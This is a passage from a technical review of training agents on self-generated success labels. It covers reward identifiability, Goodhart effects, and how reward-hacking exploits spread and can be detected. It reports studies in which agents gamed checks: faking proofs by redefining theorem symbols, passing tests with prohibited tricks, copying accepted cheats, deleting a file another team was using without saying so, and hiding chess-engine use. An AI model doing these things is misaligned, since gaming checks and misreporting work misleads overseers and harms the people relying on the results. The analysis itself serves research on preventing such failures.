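*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) uses preference pairs but not the score. At each step of an expert trajectory, the agent proposes four actions. The program discards any that it can't read or that match the expert's action, then picks the remaining action to which the agent assigns the highest probability. It labels the expert's action as preferred and the agent's as dispreferred. The method never executes the agent's action, so it doesn't test whether that action would have worked.

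These labels therefore measure agreement with an expert rather than success, which matters when a task has several good solutions. If the expert looks up a customer's order first and the agent checks the refund policy first, the label marks the agent's choice as worse even if both lead to the same outcome.

Chen and Yuille add two safeguards. The agent continues to imitate the expert during preference training, which keeps the expert's action from becoming less likely along with the rejected one. The program also presents the same decision in several formats, so that the agent learns which tool to use and not just how to format the request. Without an initial round of imitation, accuracy on the tool-use benchmark StableToolBench was zero because the agent's output drifted into a form that the program couldn't read.

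Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning on scores, is a useful comparison for this method. GRPO has the agent attempt a task several times and makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. It uses the score directly but, like preference learning, compares attempts with each other. The table gives success rates for three sizes of model on the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated customer over a long conversation.

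| Training | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 18.0% | 20.4% | 21.7% |
| Imitation with several formats | 22.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| ETO | 28.5% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| GRPO | 32.1% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2% | 38.5% | 41.4% |

Agentic-DPO scored about three points higher than GRPO with the two smaller models and about the same with the largest, where the difference was well within the variation between the three runs. Each training step took 1.6 times as long as an imitation step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO, which has to run new conversations throughout training. ETO, whose pairs depend on the scores of whole trajectories, was unreliable with the largest model, where its standard deviation was 11.8 points.

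On StableToolBench, Agentic-DPO beat GRPO by about five points at every model size. Chen and Yuille explain that GRPO's four attempts often all got the same score, leaving nothing to learn from. Self-labelling has the same problem when one of its buffers is empty. But much of the improvement over plain imitation on this benchmark came from the varied formats. With the smallest model, they raised accuracy from 57.1% to 83.4%, and the preference pairs raised it further to 90.9%.

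Agentic-DPO learns only at the states in the expert's trajectories. An agent that makes a mistake early in a conversation may end up in a state the expert never reached, which the training pairs don't cover. GRPO and self-labelling both train on the agent's own attempts, so they can learn what to do in such states if some of the attempts recover.

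## What self-labels can and cannot reveal about the intended objective

Better pairs and better training methods get more out of self-labels, but they cannot add information about the intended objective that the labels lack.

### Two objectives, one set of labels

The main argument has two premises:

1. For a given set of trajectories, the self-labels depend only on F, the threshold and the way the program draws pairs.
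2. People who want different things can write the same F.

So self-labels cannot distinguish between the things those people want. Suppose one household wants its door open and doesn't mind noise, while another wants it open without a slam. Both define F as the door's final angle and set the threshold at 60°. The robot makes the six attempts from the earlier example, T1 to T6, which open the door by between 0° and 85° and include a slam in T2. Both households get the same labels, so training on them doesn't teach the robot to behave differently in the two homes. More labels don't help, because they would also be the same for both.

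If the robot learns to open the door quietly, that behaviour must come from something other than the self-labels. The starting policy may already be gentle, perhaps because it imitated a careful person. Someone may have compared a few clips before self-labelling began. Or the reward model may happen to generalise well, for instance by giving smooth movements more reward than jerky ones. These influences matter because many policies can fit the same pairs equally well, as Hejna and colleagues point out.

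The code for F gives a human reader a clue to the intended objective. Anyone who reads "final angle" would know from their experience of doors that the robot isn't meant to tear the door off its hinges. The reward model receives only pairs and labels, so it can't make the same guess unless it has learned about doors some other way.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalise this kind of argument in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a data source as a function of the true reward. If two rewards produce the same data, no amount of it can distinguish them, and anything computed from that data is at least as ambiguous. Self-labelling involves two such steps, since the programmer turns the intended objective into F and the program turns F into labels. The labels therefore can't narrow down the intended objective any further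 than F does.

### How much of F the labels preserve

If a program compares every pair of whole trajectories by the fitness function F, the labels reveal how F ranks them. If the program applies a single threshold to F instead, the labels reveal only whether each trajectory is a success or a failure.

Six trajectories have 720 possible rankings without ties. A threshold of 60° labels three as successes and three as failures, and 36 rankings (six orders of the successes times six of the failures) place every success above every failure. The person's ranking isn't one of them, because the person prefers T4, a failure, to the slam in T2, a success. At 50° there are four successes and two failures, and 48 rankings fit the labels. These include the person's ranking, but also one that puts the slam first.

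A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks A over B 73% of the time values A 1 unit more than B, and someone who picks A 95% of the time values it 2.9 units more than B. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind reveal the sizes of the differences, whereas perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order. This is a weak reason to prefer human judges, since the proof requires their mistakes to follow the model exactly. A program can also reveal the sizes if each label's confidence depends on the difference in F, but these are differences in F rather than in the intended objective.

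When outcomes depend on chance, the best action depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a gentle pull always opens a stiff door to 40°, while a hard yank opens it to 85° half the time and otherwise not at all. The yank is slightly better on average, at 42.5°. If a successful yank reached only 75°, the average would be 37.5° and the gentle pull would be better. The three outcomes are in the same order in both cases, so comparing them can't determine which action is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to prove that perfectly consistent comparisons of total reward do not always identify the best policy. Labelling outcomes by a success threshold would favour one action, but arbitrarily. A threshold of 60° favours the yank, because only the yank can reach it, while a threshold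 of 30° favours the gentle pull, which always reaches it.

Another ambiguity remains even if F is perfect. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one is preferred. But in a task that ends when the robot reaches its goal, the constant can reverse the robot's aim. A robot that loses a point at every step will hurry to finish, while one that gains a point at every step does best by never finishing. Knox and colleagues found that reward models based on summed reward performed extremely badly in such tasks without a workaround. A common workaround is to make every attempt last the same number of steps. Hejna and colleagues' method avoids the problem because it trains a policy, whose probabilities must add up to 1.

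Comparisons also can't reveal the reward for events that never happen in training. If a real door can jam but the simulated one can't, the reward for a jammed door depends entirely on how the reward model generalises.

### People judge decisions as well as totals

Even if F gives every step the score a person would want, self-labels on segments may differ from that person's labels. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge a segment by its regret (its shortfall from the best available actions), as contrastive preference learning assumes, rather than by its total reward. In one of their examples, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because it ends before the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

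To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people to play a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. They collected 1,812 comparisons of short segments from 50 participants who had understood the rules. The regret model predicted these choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses roughly correspond to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. The advantage is modest, but because everyone had learned the same objective, it reflects how people judge segments rather than what they want. With small training sets, the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often, though with enough comparisons both models always did.

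Human comparisons and self-labels may measure different things, which is a problem for methods that train one reward model on both. The problem did not arise in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, because their scripted teacher also added up rewards, but it could arise with a real person.

A programmer can't easily switch to regret, because calculating it requires knowing how well the best policy would have done from each state. Comparing whole attempts is more practical. If two attempts in a deterministic environment start in the same state and run until the task ends, the one with the higher total score also has the lower regret.

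### Can an earlier teacher supply what F leaves out?

Hu and colleagues have a reply to the identification argument, although they offer it as a reason not to copy successful attempts directly. Their reward model learns from a teacher before it sees any self-labels, so it can already rank the successes and give a smooth opening more reward than a clumsy one. The policy then produces more of the better successes, which go into the success buffer, and the data improves from round to round. They express this as

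E[r̂(τ)] under the new policy > E[r̂(τ)] under the old policy

where r̂ is the learned reward.

The reply is right that a teacher can supply information that F lacks. If the teacher saw a slam and a quiet opening and preferred the quiet one, the reward model may have learned the difference. That information would come from the teacher, so this is consistent with the argument.

The inequality measures improvement with r̂, so it does not show that behaviour improves by the intended objective. The policy is trained to increase r̂, so the inequality holds whenever that training works, whatever r̂ rewards. Suppose r̂ wrongly gives 3 points for a slam and 2 for a quiet opening. If the share of slams rises from 50% to 80%, the average learned reward rises from 2.5 to 2.8, even though the household wants quiet.

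Self-labels can also undo what the teacher taught. In the last phase, the teacher stops answering and the reward model trains on self-labels alone. A slam moves the door a long way, so slams are probably more common among successes. Suppose they appear in 40% of the segments from successes and 10% of those from failures. In 36% of pairs, only the successful segment contains a slam (0.4 × 0.9), and in 6%, only the failed one does (0.1 × 0.6). The segment with the slam therefore wins in six out of seven of these pairs. If nothing else distinguished the segments, the best fit to these labels would give a slam 1.8 points more than a quiet movement, even if the teacher had taught the reward model to penalise slams.

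The reply therefore works only if the teacher compared the right successes, the reward model generalises correctly from those comparisons to behaviour the teacher never saw, and later self-labels don't reverse what it learned. The experiments used a scripted teacher, so they can't establish whether these conditions hold with people.

### When F is enough

Under some conditions, F can replace the intended objective. If outcomes are certain and the program compares whole trajectories by their scores, F only needs to rank them in the same order as the intended objective does. If the program instead uses a single threshold to separate successes from failures, every success must be better than every failure, and people must not care which success they get. A mathematical proof checker comes close to meeting these conditions if the only goal is a valid proof, but it is not enough for someone who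 also wants the proof to be readable.

When outcomes depend on chance, it is not enough for F to rank outcomes in the same order as the intended objective. The intended objective must equal a × F + b, where a is positive, so that a higher average F always means a higher average on the intended objective. The labels must also preserve the sizes of the differences in F.

These conditions have to hold for every trajectory the trained policy might produce, including kinds that were not in the buffers. They are stricter than necessary, because F can lead training to a good policy even if it ranks poor policies in the wrong order.

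*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) considers a different standard, calling a proxy reward unhackable if increasing its expected total can never decrease the expected total of the true reward. When a policy can choose any mixture of actions, this almost never holds unless the two rewards are equivalent or one of them is constant. As a rough analogy, if one person wants to go north and another wants to go north-east, many steps help both, but a step that is mostly west and slightly north takes the first person closer to their goal and the second further away. If the choice is limited to a finite set of policies, some meaningfully different rewards form unhackable pairs. Using F to choose between ten finished policies is therefore less risky than using it to train a new one.

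### A favourable case

An imperfect F can still be useful. Suppose that F and the intended objective both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across a policy's attempts, with a correlation of 0.8, and that each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The top 1% of attempts by F have an average F of 2.67. The intended objective rises by 0.8 on average when F rises by 1, so these attempts average 2.13 on the intended objective. Selecting the top 1% by the intended objective itself would give an average of 2.67, so selecting by F achieves 80% of the possible gain.

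*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) analyses cases like this by treating the proxy (here F) as the true reward (the intended objective) plus independent noise. Selecting for high F then raises both, in proportion to their variances. With a correlation of 0.8, the intended objective accounts for 64% of the variance in F and noise for 36%. Measured in standard deviations of the intended objective, the selected attempts are 3.33 above average on F, with 2.13 coming from the intended objective and 1.20 from noise.

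Within the selected 1%, the correlation between F and the intended objective falls from 0.8 to 0.38, so F is a much poorer guide to which of those attempts is best. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that this correlation shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, while the intended objective keeps rising. They call this benign Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

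### Why training breaks the assumption

A higher F can mean a worse result even on average, so noise is not the only problem, as the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* show. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and optimised policies on proxy models trained to imitate it. As the policies moved further from their starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the same rise and fall appears when policies train directly on preferences without a reward model.

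Selecting the top 1% only picks from attempts the policy already makes, whereas training creates new behaviour, for which the old correlation may not hold. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this difference. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. It is hackable if a policy that maximises it can get less true reward than the reference policy.

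One example is a traffic simulation in which a policy controls some of the cars. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a good proxy. But the policy can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps the highway clear while other drivers wait indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so it barely affects the correlation seen in ordinary traffic.

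Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward. With all gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, it is

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how much behaviour has changed. To compute it, we divide how often the new policy visits each state-action pair by how often the reference policy did, average these ratios over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1. The bound applies only if the reference policy also visited every state-action pair that the new policy visits.

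The selection example fits this formula if each whole attempt counts as one action. Keeping only the top 1% makes those attempts 100 times as common, so χ² is 99. With r = 0.8 and a gain of 2.67 in F, the lower limit is −4.1, which guarantees nothing. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case more precisely:

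worst gain = r × gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)

The table applies this to a normally distributed F with a correlation of 0.8.

| Share of attempts kept | Average F | Gain if both are normal | Gain in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.40 | −0.06 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.13 | −3.62 |

The gain of 2.13 therefore depends on the bell curves as well as the correlation. In the worst case, the intended objective follows F fairly closely for most attempts but falls sharply where F is highest, as it would if the widest openings came from tearing the door off its hinges. These attempts are so rare that they barely affect the correlation. But a policy whose success rate rises from 1% to 100% has changed its behaviour at least as much as in the bottom row. With a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee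 already fails for a policy that starts with a success rate of 10%.

As Liu and colleagues point out, the true reward for behaviour that the reference policy never shows can be arbitrarily bad without changing the correlation.

Keeping the policy close to the reference helps, but how closeness is measured matters. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. The reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand, and unrestricted training on the proxy lowered this to −599.0 thousand. A KL penalty on changes to individual actions brought it back to −73.4 thousand, still no better than the reference, because small reductions in dose can add up to large changes in glucose levels. A χ² penalty on changes in which states and actions the policy visits gave −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand from training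 on the true reward.

A penalty like this limits the damage but doesn't supply the information the proxy left out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets that information from feedback and proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy.

### When a few errors are enormous

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that optimising a measure can become useless or even harmful, depending on how often its error is extreme. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Most such errors may still be small, but when F is exceptionally high, the most likely explanation is an enormous error rather than an exceptionally good attempt.

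*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed and heavy-tailed error, assuming the error is independent of the intended objective. If the error has light enough tails and the intended objective has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher values of F raises the intended objective without limit. If the error has much heavier tails than the intended objective, the same selection eventually returns the objective's average to its level before selection.

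A KL penalty does not solve this problem. Suppose a simulator glitch gives a score of 10,000, and the reference policy triggers it once in 100,000 attempts. A policy that triggers it once in 1,000 attempts raises the average score by about 10, but its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.004. The penalty barely increases because the policy behaves as before in nearly every other attempt.

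The outcome can be worse if the error depends on the intended objective. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which attempts with large errors tend to do badly on the intended objective, as might happen if gaming the score left less time for the task. The intended objective averages 1 at first, but in one version, requiring a score above 100 lowers that average to about 0.0001. The intended objective falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so how the error relates to the objective can matter as much as how large the error gets.

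Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for chatbots and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. This is encouraging for those models, though the errors are probably not independent of what people want. The finding is little evidence about hand-written fitness functions, where one fault in a simulator can produce an absurd score.

Self-labelling has an advantage here because comparing trajectories in pairs limits the influence of outliers. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. But the learned reward is unbounded unless the programmer adds a bound, and a threshold does not protect against attempts that reach it in the wrong way.

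## How training exploits a flawed fitness function, and the signs of it

An exploit is a behaviour that reaches the threshold without doing what people wanted. It can work because F leaves out something that matters, F measures the right thing badly, or the agent can change the measurement. Researchers call all three cases reward hacking, but each needs a different fix.

### Three ways for a bad attempt to pass

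The slammed door is an example of an omission. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more serious one. In a safety test, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. If F measured only the free space, it would measure it accurately and pass the attempt. Adding the missing part, such as a veto on deleting files in use, would repair F, but somebody has to think of it first.

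Test suites for code often have the right goal, a correct program, but check for it badly. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass all three. Random checking errors tend to average out over training, but these errors persist because the same wrong program passes every time. Zhang trained a small language model with the original tests as its score, and an identical copy with a separate suite of about 105 tests per task. In 2,821 cases, the original tests rewarded a program that the larger suite rejected. Zhang reviewed every case and confirmed that about 48% of the programs were wrong, a problem that better tests would fix.

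The third fault can defeat even a proof checker, which is close to an ideal F. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment, published in September 2026, in which a group of agents worked on mathematical problems. One agent redefined the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true while its text stayed the same. The checker then accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly before this exploit helped them clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. More checks of the same kind would not have helped, because the agent could edit what they applied to, so the fix is to keep the measurement where the agent cannot alter it.

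The exploit spread because the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library. Other agents searched the library for good techniques and found the fake proofs. About 24% of the agents objected, for instance by auditing proofs or warning the others, but they could not remove the fakes.

### How self-labelling spreads an exploit

Self-labelling has a similar loop, with a success buffer instead of a library. An exploit passes the threshold, so the program stores it as a success. The program then labels segments from it as the preferred ones in their pairs, the reward model learns to reward them, and the policy produces more of them in the next batch.

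Suppose that 2% of attempts use an exploit that always passes, while the other 98% are honest and pass half the time. Out of 100 attempts, the buffer receives two exploits and 49 honest successes. If the next batch copies that mix, exploits make up 3.9% of it. Since exploits pass twice as often as honest attempts, their odds double every round:

odds after n rounds = (2/98) × 2ⁿ

After six rounds the odds are 1.31 to one, or 57% of attempts. The table gives rounded figures.

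| Round | Exploits | Attempts that pass F | Attempts that honestly succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 51% | 49% |
| 1 | 4% | 52% | 48% |
| 2 | 8% | 54% | 46% |
| 3 | 14% | 57% | 43% |
| 4 | 25% | 62% | 38% |
| 5 | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| 6 | 57% | 78% | 22% |

Someone who watched only F would see steady progress while the share of attempts that actually did the task fell by more than half. The decline is easy to miss at first because that share drops by only six points in the first three rounds.

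Each round multiplies the odds of an exploit by the exploit's pass rate divided by the honest pass rate. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, exploits would need 37 rounds to become the majority. If they passed 10% of the time, exploits would need only two. Exploits therefore spread fastest on tasks the agent can't yet do. This is a problem because those are also the tasks where a success test is most useful as a substitute for a hand-written reward.

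Training through a reward model can spread an exploit faster than copying successful trajectories does. Legitimate movements appear in both the success and failure buffers, so they are preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, while an exploit that always passes the fitness function appears only in the success buffer and is never rejected. The reward model may learn to use the exploit as its strongest predictor of success, and a policy that maximises the learned reward may then switch to it within a round or two.

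A starting share of 2% may also be too low for current agents. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of tasks honestly, and 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. More than a third of a success buffer filled from those attempts would be exploits before any training. Stricter instructions reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to.

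### What slows the loop

The calculation keeps the honest pass rate at 50%, but the only honest attempts in the buffer are ones that passed, so copying them should make the policy better at the task. If the policy could repeat those successes perfectly, every honest attempt would pass from the second batch on, and exploits would stay at 3.9%. The outcome depends on whether the policy learns the task faster than it learns the exploit.

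Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this race for GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same task. They treat training as natural selection between good and bad solutions. If p is the share of bad ones, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is a constant for the speed of learning, σ is the standard deviation of the score, and J is the pass rate of good solutions minus the pass rate of bad ones. When J is positive, bad solutions die out, and checking errors only slow this down. When J is negative, bad solutions take over. Experiments on a coding task, with artificial errors added to the score, showed the same switch at J = 0.

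If we count honest attempts as good and exploits as bad, J in the earlier example is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so exploits still take over. But they spread more slowly at first than under simple copying, because the p² term slows their growth while they are rare. At 2%, their log-odds rise less than a tenth as fast as at 50%. An exploit the policy never tries can't spread.

An exploit can enter through the data used to prepare the policy, so that last point offers less protection than it seems to. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an environment that records both whether a program passes its tests and whether its answer is mathematically correct. When 1% of the examples a model first learned to imitate were cheats, the model learned to cheat, and the cheating resurfaced during later reinforcement learning.

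Zhang's experiment is the best evidence that training doesn't always make models exploit a flawed fitness function more. Over 400 training steps, the rate of rewarded wrong programs stayed flat in two families of small models and fell in a third. A run twice as long showed no growth either. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching the models to look for weak tests. In the most common group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the models had no single trick to copy. The original tests overstated performance by 8.37 points, but the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower than the comparison model on new tasks.

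These were ordinary bugs in short programs written by models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Correct programs also passed the tests, so wrong ones had little or no advantage. The risk of exploitation is much greater when a larger model can work out how the tests operate and can't otherwise solve the task. Zhang limits the conclusion to this scale and cites other work in which models increasingly exploited a grading rubric during training.

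Trusted data can also hold exploits back. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on outputs chosen by a reward function maximises that reward. It also shows that mixing in real data at every round can make the loop stable. But a stable loop may still contain many exploits. In the earlier example, suppose that 20% of each batch imitates trusted demonstrations and the rest copies the success buffer. The exploit share then follows

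next share = 0.8 × 2x / (1 + x)

where x is the current share. It levels off at 60%. For the exploit to die out, trusted demonstrations would have to make up at least half of each batch.

### Current agents judged by task success

Exploits are common enough in current agents to matter. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the British government institute's capability evaluations, though rates differ enormously between models. In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan launched a public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its reward-hacking test puts agents through 25 ordinary task scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.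 The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
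| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is large, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences in the table mean little. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too wide to be chance. Rates also differ a lot between models from the same developer, from 8.0% to 62.8% for Google, so training agents on task success does not inevitably produce a high rate.

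Rates like these depend on how the rules are worded. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never mentioned this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. Some apparent cheating may come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, though leaving the engine out of the final answer is harder to excuse.

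#### Cheating that spreads after acceptance

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when agents can see which work a program has accepted. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as a cheat if it used a prohibited trick to make the faulty test pass.

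Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code. A program marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Self-labelling sorts attempts into two buffers in the same way. Correct programs always failed these tests, so a success buffer filled from these problems would contain almost only exploits.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling the team that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with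 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents seem to treat the label partly as permission, but the code also shows them a method that works. Self-labelling should handle rejected exploits better, because they go into the failure buffer and training discourages them. Accepted exploits are harder to discourage in both settings. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the record had no labels, but 82% did when it marked the cheat as accepted.

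In some settings, cheating carried over to other tasks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

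Models again differed. After seeing a single accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, and 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents did, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Neither study shows that self-labelling causes cheating. Gray Swan tested finished models, whose developers combine many training methods. Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so the cheating spread through what they read, not through training. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. Isolating the effect would require training two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with self-labels and the other with human comparisons, and counting the exploits in each.

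### Human judges can be fooled too

Training can exploit human comparisons too. *OpenAI's Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The people comparing the clips couldn't judge depth well, and they preferred the clips that looked like a grasp. The reward model then learns from the mistaken choice and the policy repeats the trick, just as it would with a bad F.

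The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. This repaired the measurement, much like adding better tests to a suite. A program that checked whether the object moved with the hand would probably have caught the trick, but it would miss a slammed door that anyone in the room would notice. People and fitness functions tend to make different mistakes, so we can use each to check the other.

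### Warning signs

The clearest sign is that F keeps rising while human ratings of the same attempts stall or fall. In the earlier calculation, the pass rate climbed by 27 points while honest successes dropped by 27. Ratings can also stall without any exploitation, for example if the attempts are already so good that people can't see further improvement. It helps to ask raters whether an attempt did the task at all, as well as which of two they prefer.

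Scores that cluster just above the threshold are another sign, though only a graded F can show it. Suppose the door must open to 60°, and five attempts end between 55° and 60° while 40 end between 60° and 65°. Ordinary variation rarely produces such a jump, so the policy has probably learned where the threshold is. This isn't necessarily cheating, because self-labels give even an honest policy no reason to open the door further. But the attempts just above the threshold are the ones to watch first.

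A second measure, which training doesn't use, may fall while F rises. For the door this could be the force on the hinges, and for code a separate set of tests. The second measure has to fail in different ways from F. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting exploits in programming tasks and found that extra hidden tests helped very little, while a language model that read the code was highly effective in clear cases. Such a model may do less well with subtle bugs. In a small follow-up, Zhang found that two frontier models were poor at recognising their own wrong programs that had passed the tests.

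Strategies may also become uniform as one exploit replaces many honest methods, but this is the weakest of the signs. Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO one solution eventually crowds out the others even when the checker is perfect, so a policy can become uniform by settling on a good method. Variety doesn't rule out an exploit either, since Zhang's 55 wrong programs were all different. A sudden change of strategy together with a jump in the score deserves more attention. In the DeepMind case, the agents cleared 34 problems in less than half an hour after failing to solve them earlier.

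Some of this can be predicted before training starts. Zhang took 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Tasks with more of these solutions tended to be the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The count therefore helps identify tasks where F is likely to reward wrong programs, though in Zhang's experiments those rewards did little damage to the final model.

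## How self-labels compare with human judgements

We can only find out by experiment whether human errors or fitness function errors do more damage in training. Researchers have run such experiments since 2017, at first with arcade games and simulated robots. In most of them, the computed labels came from a scripted teacher that added up the benchmark's reward for each segment, not from a threshold on F, so the results are only indirect evidence about self-labels. Two studies of reward search give more direct evidence because they compared a hand-written measure of success with people doing the same job. For language-model agents, the best evidence comes from software maintainers who reviewed code that had already passed its tests.

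### Games and simulated robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were usually slightly less effective than the same number of scripted ones. On their robot tasks, a human label was between half as effective as a scripted label and equally effective. On Ant, however, human labels worked better than scripted ones because people preferred clips of the robot standing upright. The final measure was still the benchmark's reward, so this preference helped by rewarding a useful step towards the task.

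Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that this kind of help can also backfire. Their agents first imitated an expert's play in nine Atari games, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs a script compared the clips by game score, and in the rest contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning compared them. At the contractors' usual speed, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours.

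Human labels led to a higher score than scripted ones only in Beamrider. The scores were about equal in most of the other games, but human labels led to clearly lower scores in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

The contractors labelled between 5% and 10% of pairs wrongly. To measure the effect of such errors, Ibarz and colleagues made the script mislabel pairs at various rates. Errors at the contractors' rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and a few wrong labels can outweigh the right ones.

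In Breakout and Pong, the results reflect the contractors' preference for hitting the ball over scoring points, rather than mistakes. Dropping the ball sometimes earned the agent the most learned reward, because it got an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive.

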